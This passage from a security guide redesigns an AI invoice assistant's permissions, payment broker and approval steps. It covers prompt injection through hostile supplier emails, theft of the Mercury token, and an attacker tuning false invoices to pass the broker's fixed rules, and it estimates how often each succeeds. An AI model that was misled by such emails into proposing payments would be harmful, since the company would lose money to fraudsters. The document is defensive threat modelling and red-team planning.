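The company moves suppliers' invoices to a dedicated mailbox and registers the assistant in Entra as an application with its own identity. The assistant keeps one mail permission, the application form of `Mail.Read`, which an administrator restricts to that mailbox. `Mail.ReadBasic` would be narrower but doesn't include attachments, so the assistant couldn't open an invoice. The assistant now signs in as itself, using a private key that stays in hardware, so it needs no refresh token.

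The assistant also stops paying suppliers directly. It drafts a ledger entry, and the employee compares the draft with the invoice and the purchase order. If all three match, she confirms the draft under her own sign-in, which creates a verified invoice record that the assistant can't edit. A broker then checks that the payee, amount and invoice number in the proposed payment match the record, and marks the record as used so that the same invoice can't be paid twice.

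The broker holds a "Custom" Mercury token with only the `RequestSendMoney` scope, so any payment it requests stays queued until a person approves it in Mercury's dashboard.

| Principal | Credential | What it can do | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accounts employee | Her passkey | Turn a draft into a verified invoice record | When the company closes her account |
| The assistant, for mail | An access token | `Mail.Read` in the invoice mailbox | After about an hour |
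| The assistant, for the ledger | An access token for the MCP server | Create drafts | After an hour |
| The MCP server | A token it obtains by exchange | Create drafts | No later than the assistant's token |
| The broker | A "Custom" token | `RequestSendMoney` | After 45 days without use |
| The approver | Her own sign-in | Release queued payments | When the company closes her account |
| The 200 suppliers | None | Nothing directly, but their emails still enter the assistant's context | Not applicable |

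The same four attacks now achieve less:

| Class | Precondition now | Control now in place | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential theft | The thief copies a live token from the assistant or the broker | Short-lived mail tokens, and approval of every payment | Reading invoices for about an hour, or filling the approval queue with false requests |
| Impersonation | The fraudster must deceive a person | The program takes instructions only from the employee's signed-in session | A convincing message sent straight to the approver |
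| Abuse of delegated authority | The false details must survive the employee's comparison | The broker refuses any payment without a matching record | A wrong figure in a draft that the employee doesn't notice |
| Privilege escalation | An administrator must make a mistake | The assistant can't write to its settings or to the broker's rules | A role or permission that is broader than the job needs |

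The last row would need attention even if the company adopted Microsoft's agent identities. Microsoft blocks the most powerful roles for these identities but allows others, including Exchange Administrator, which manages an organisation's mail system. In Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026), a tester tried to assign 1,041 permissions to agent identities. Microsoft blocked 97 and allowed 944, including six that Compass rates as dangerous. The blocks prevent some mistakes, but they don't limit an invoice assistant to the permissions it needs.

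Repeating the calculations shows where the redesign helps and where it doesn't:

| Measure | First version | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Useful life of stolen mail credentials | At least 2,160 hours | About 1 hour |
| Useful life of a stolen Mercury token | Until someone revokes it | The same, but each payment needs approval |
| Payment actions open to a misled assistant | 600 | 1 for each verified invoice |
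| Payment actions open to a thief with the Mercury token | 600, from an approved address only | 200 requests, from any address |
| Chance of at least one harmful payment in 100 hostile messages | 63% | 5% to 39% |

The Mercury token is the weakest part of the new design. Its scope covers an operation rather than a payee, so a thief who copies it can bypass the broker and request payments to all 200 payees. Mercury doesn't require a list of allowed IP addresses for this scope because it relies on a person to approve each payment. The company has therefore replaced a limit on where the token works with the approver's judgement, which is a good choice against a misled assistant but less clearly so against a thief.

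Switching to a provider such as Revolut could close some of this gap. Its *Business API* can require a signature and a timestamp on every request, so a thief would need the signing key as well as the API key. Revolut's older tokens, now deprecated, had a dangerously broad `WRITE` scope that covered both drafting payments and updating payees, so an assistant that needed to draft payments could also update payees. According to Revolut's *Payment drafts*, a person has to submit each draft before the money moves, as in the redesign.

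The range of 5% to 39% comes from two further assumptions. Suppose that hostile messages still mislead the assistant 1% of the time, that the broker's rules stop nine in ten of the resulting payments, and that people refuse half of the rest. The chance that a hostile message leads to a payment is then 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0005, or 4.9% over 100 messages. Because the rules are fixed, an attacker who works out which false invoices pass can send only those, and the rules then stop nothing. The chance per message rises to 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 39% over 100 messages. The company should plan for the higher figure, because the lower one assumes that the attacker is guessing.

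A commercial product already works much like the redesign. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes an invoice agent for its Business Central accounting software that has its own identity and creates only drafts. A person must approve each new supplier and each conversion of a draft into an invoice. Microsoft reports testing the agent with malicious invoices, but the FAQ doesn't give the results, so a buyer would still have to estimate *p*.

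### An invoice for goods that never arrived

Suppose the company orders 100 chairs at $80 each from a supplier it has used for years. The supplier delivers 60 but invoices the company for all 100. The assistant copies the figures correctly, and the employee confirms that they match the purchase order. The broker finds a verified record for $8,000, the approver sees a familiar name, and the company pays the full amount, including $3,200 for the 40 chairs it didn't receive.

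Nobody misled the model, and all credentials and permissions were correct. The missing fact is how many chairs arrived, which neither the invoice nor the order can show. The person who received the delivery has to record the number, and the approver has to refuse payment until that record matches the invoice. For a service such as cleaning, the manager who used it has to confirm that the work took place.

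This fraud is much older than AI agents, but the assistant can make it easier. When the employee typed in each invoice herself, she might have remembered a complaint about missing chairs. Now she checks a finished draft against an order, and both list 100 chairs. The company should name the person responsible for confirming each delivery before it switches the assistant on, because the assistant may remove an informal check that nobody wrote down.

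### What a reviewer should demand

The reviewer should be someone who didn't build the assistant, and should ask for evidence from the running system instead of design documents. The assessment is complete only when the reviewer has all of the following:

1. **A list of grants taken from the issuers.** The reviewer compares the team's table with exports from Entra, Mercury and the ledger. If the company uses Microsoft's agent identities, the list must include permissions granted to the blueprint, a template whose permissions can pass automatically to every agent made from it.

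2. **Real tokens, decoded.** Each must show the expected audience, permissions and expiry time. A setting for one application isn't enough, because a policy for the whole organisation overrides it. Microsoft may also issue tokens that last up to 28 hours when both the program and the service support rapid revocation.

3. **Refusals from the live controls.** The assistant must fail to read a colleague's mailbox. This matters because `Mail.Read` would cover every mailbox if the administrator forgot the restriction. The broker must refuse an unverified payee, a changed amount and a second payment of the same invoice. Mercury must refuse an immediate payment with the "Custom" token.

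4. **Results from hostile messages.** The team should test the whole installation, using Mercury's sandbox for payments, and report every attempt as well as every success. If the true success rate were 1%, 300 independent attempts would all fail about 5% of the time. A clean result from 20 attempts is therefore weak evidence, and even 300 say little about attacks that the team didn't try.

5. **One payment traced from end to end.** The reviewer picks a payment from last month and follows it back through the approver, the verified record and the assistant's context to the original email. The retention period has to be long enough for this. Microsoft keeps the Payables Agent's prompts and responses for 20 days, so they could be gone before anyone questions an invoice with 30 days to pay. Microsoft also lists as a known issue in its preview that audit logs don't distinguish agent identities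 from others.

6. **A comparison of payment requests.** Every request in Mercury's queue should have a matching entry in the broker's log. Mercury sends no notification when a request enters the queue, so the company has to check for new ones regularly. A request without an entry points to a copied token.

7. **A timed revocation.** The team withdraws the assistant's access during a test and records when each service first refuses it. The result should replace the one-hour estimate in the table if it is longer.

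8. **Proof that two people are involved.** Mercury prevents the person who created the token from approving its payments, but that may be an IT administrator. The employee who verifies invoices could then approve them too if she has permission to send money. The reviewer should see her try to release a payment and fail.

9. **A named owner for everything that remains possible.** For the chairs, this is the person who confirms deliveries, and the reviewer should check that she knows it. Each entry also needs a date for the next review, and a new tool, model, permission or payment provider should bring that date forward.
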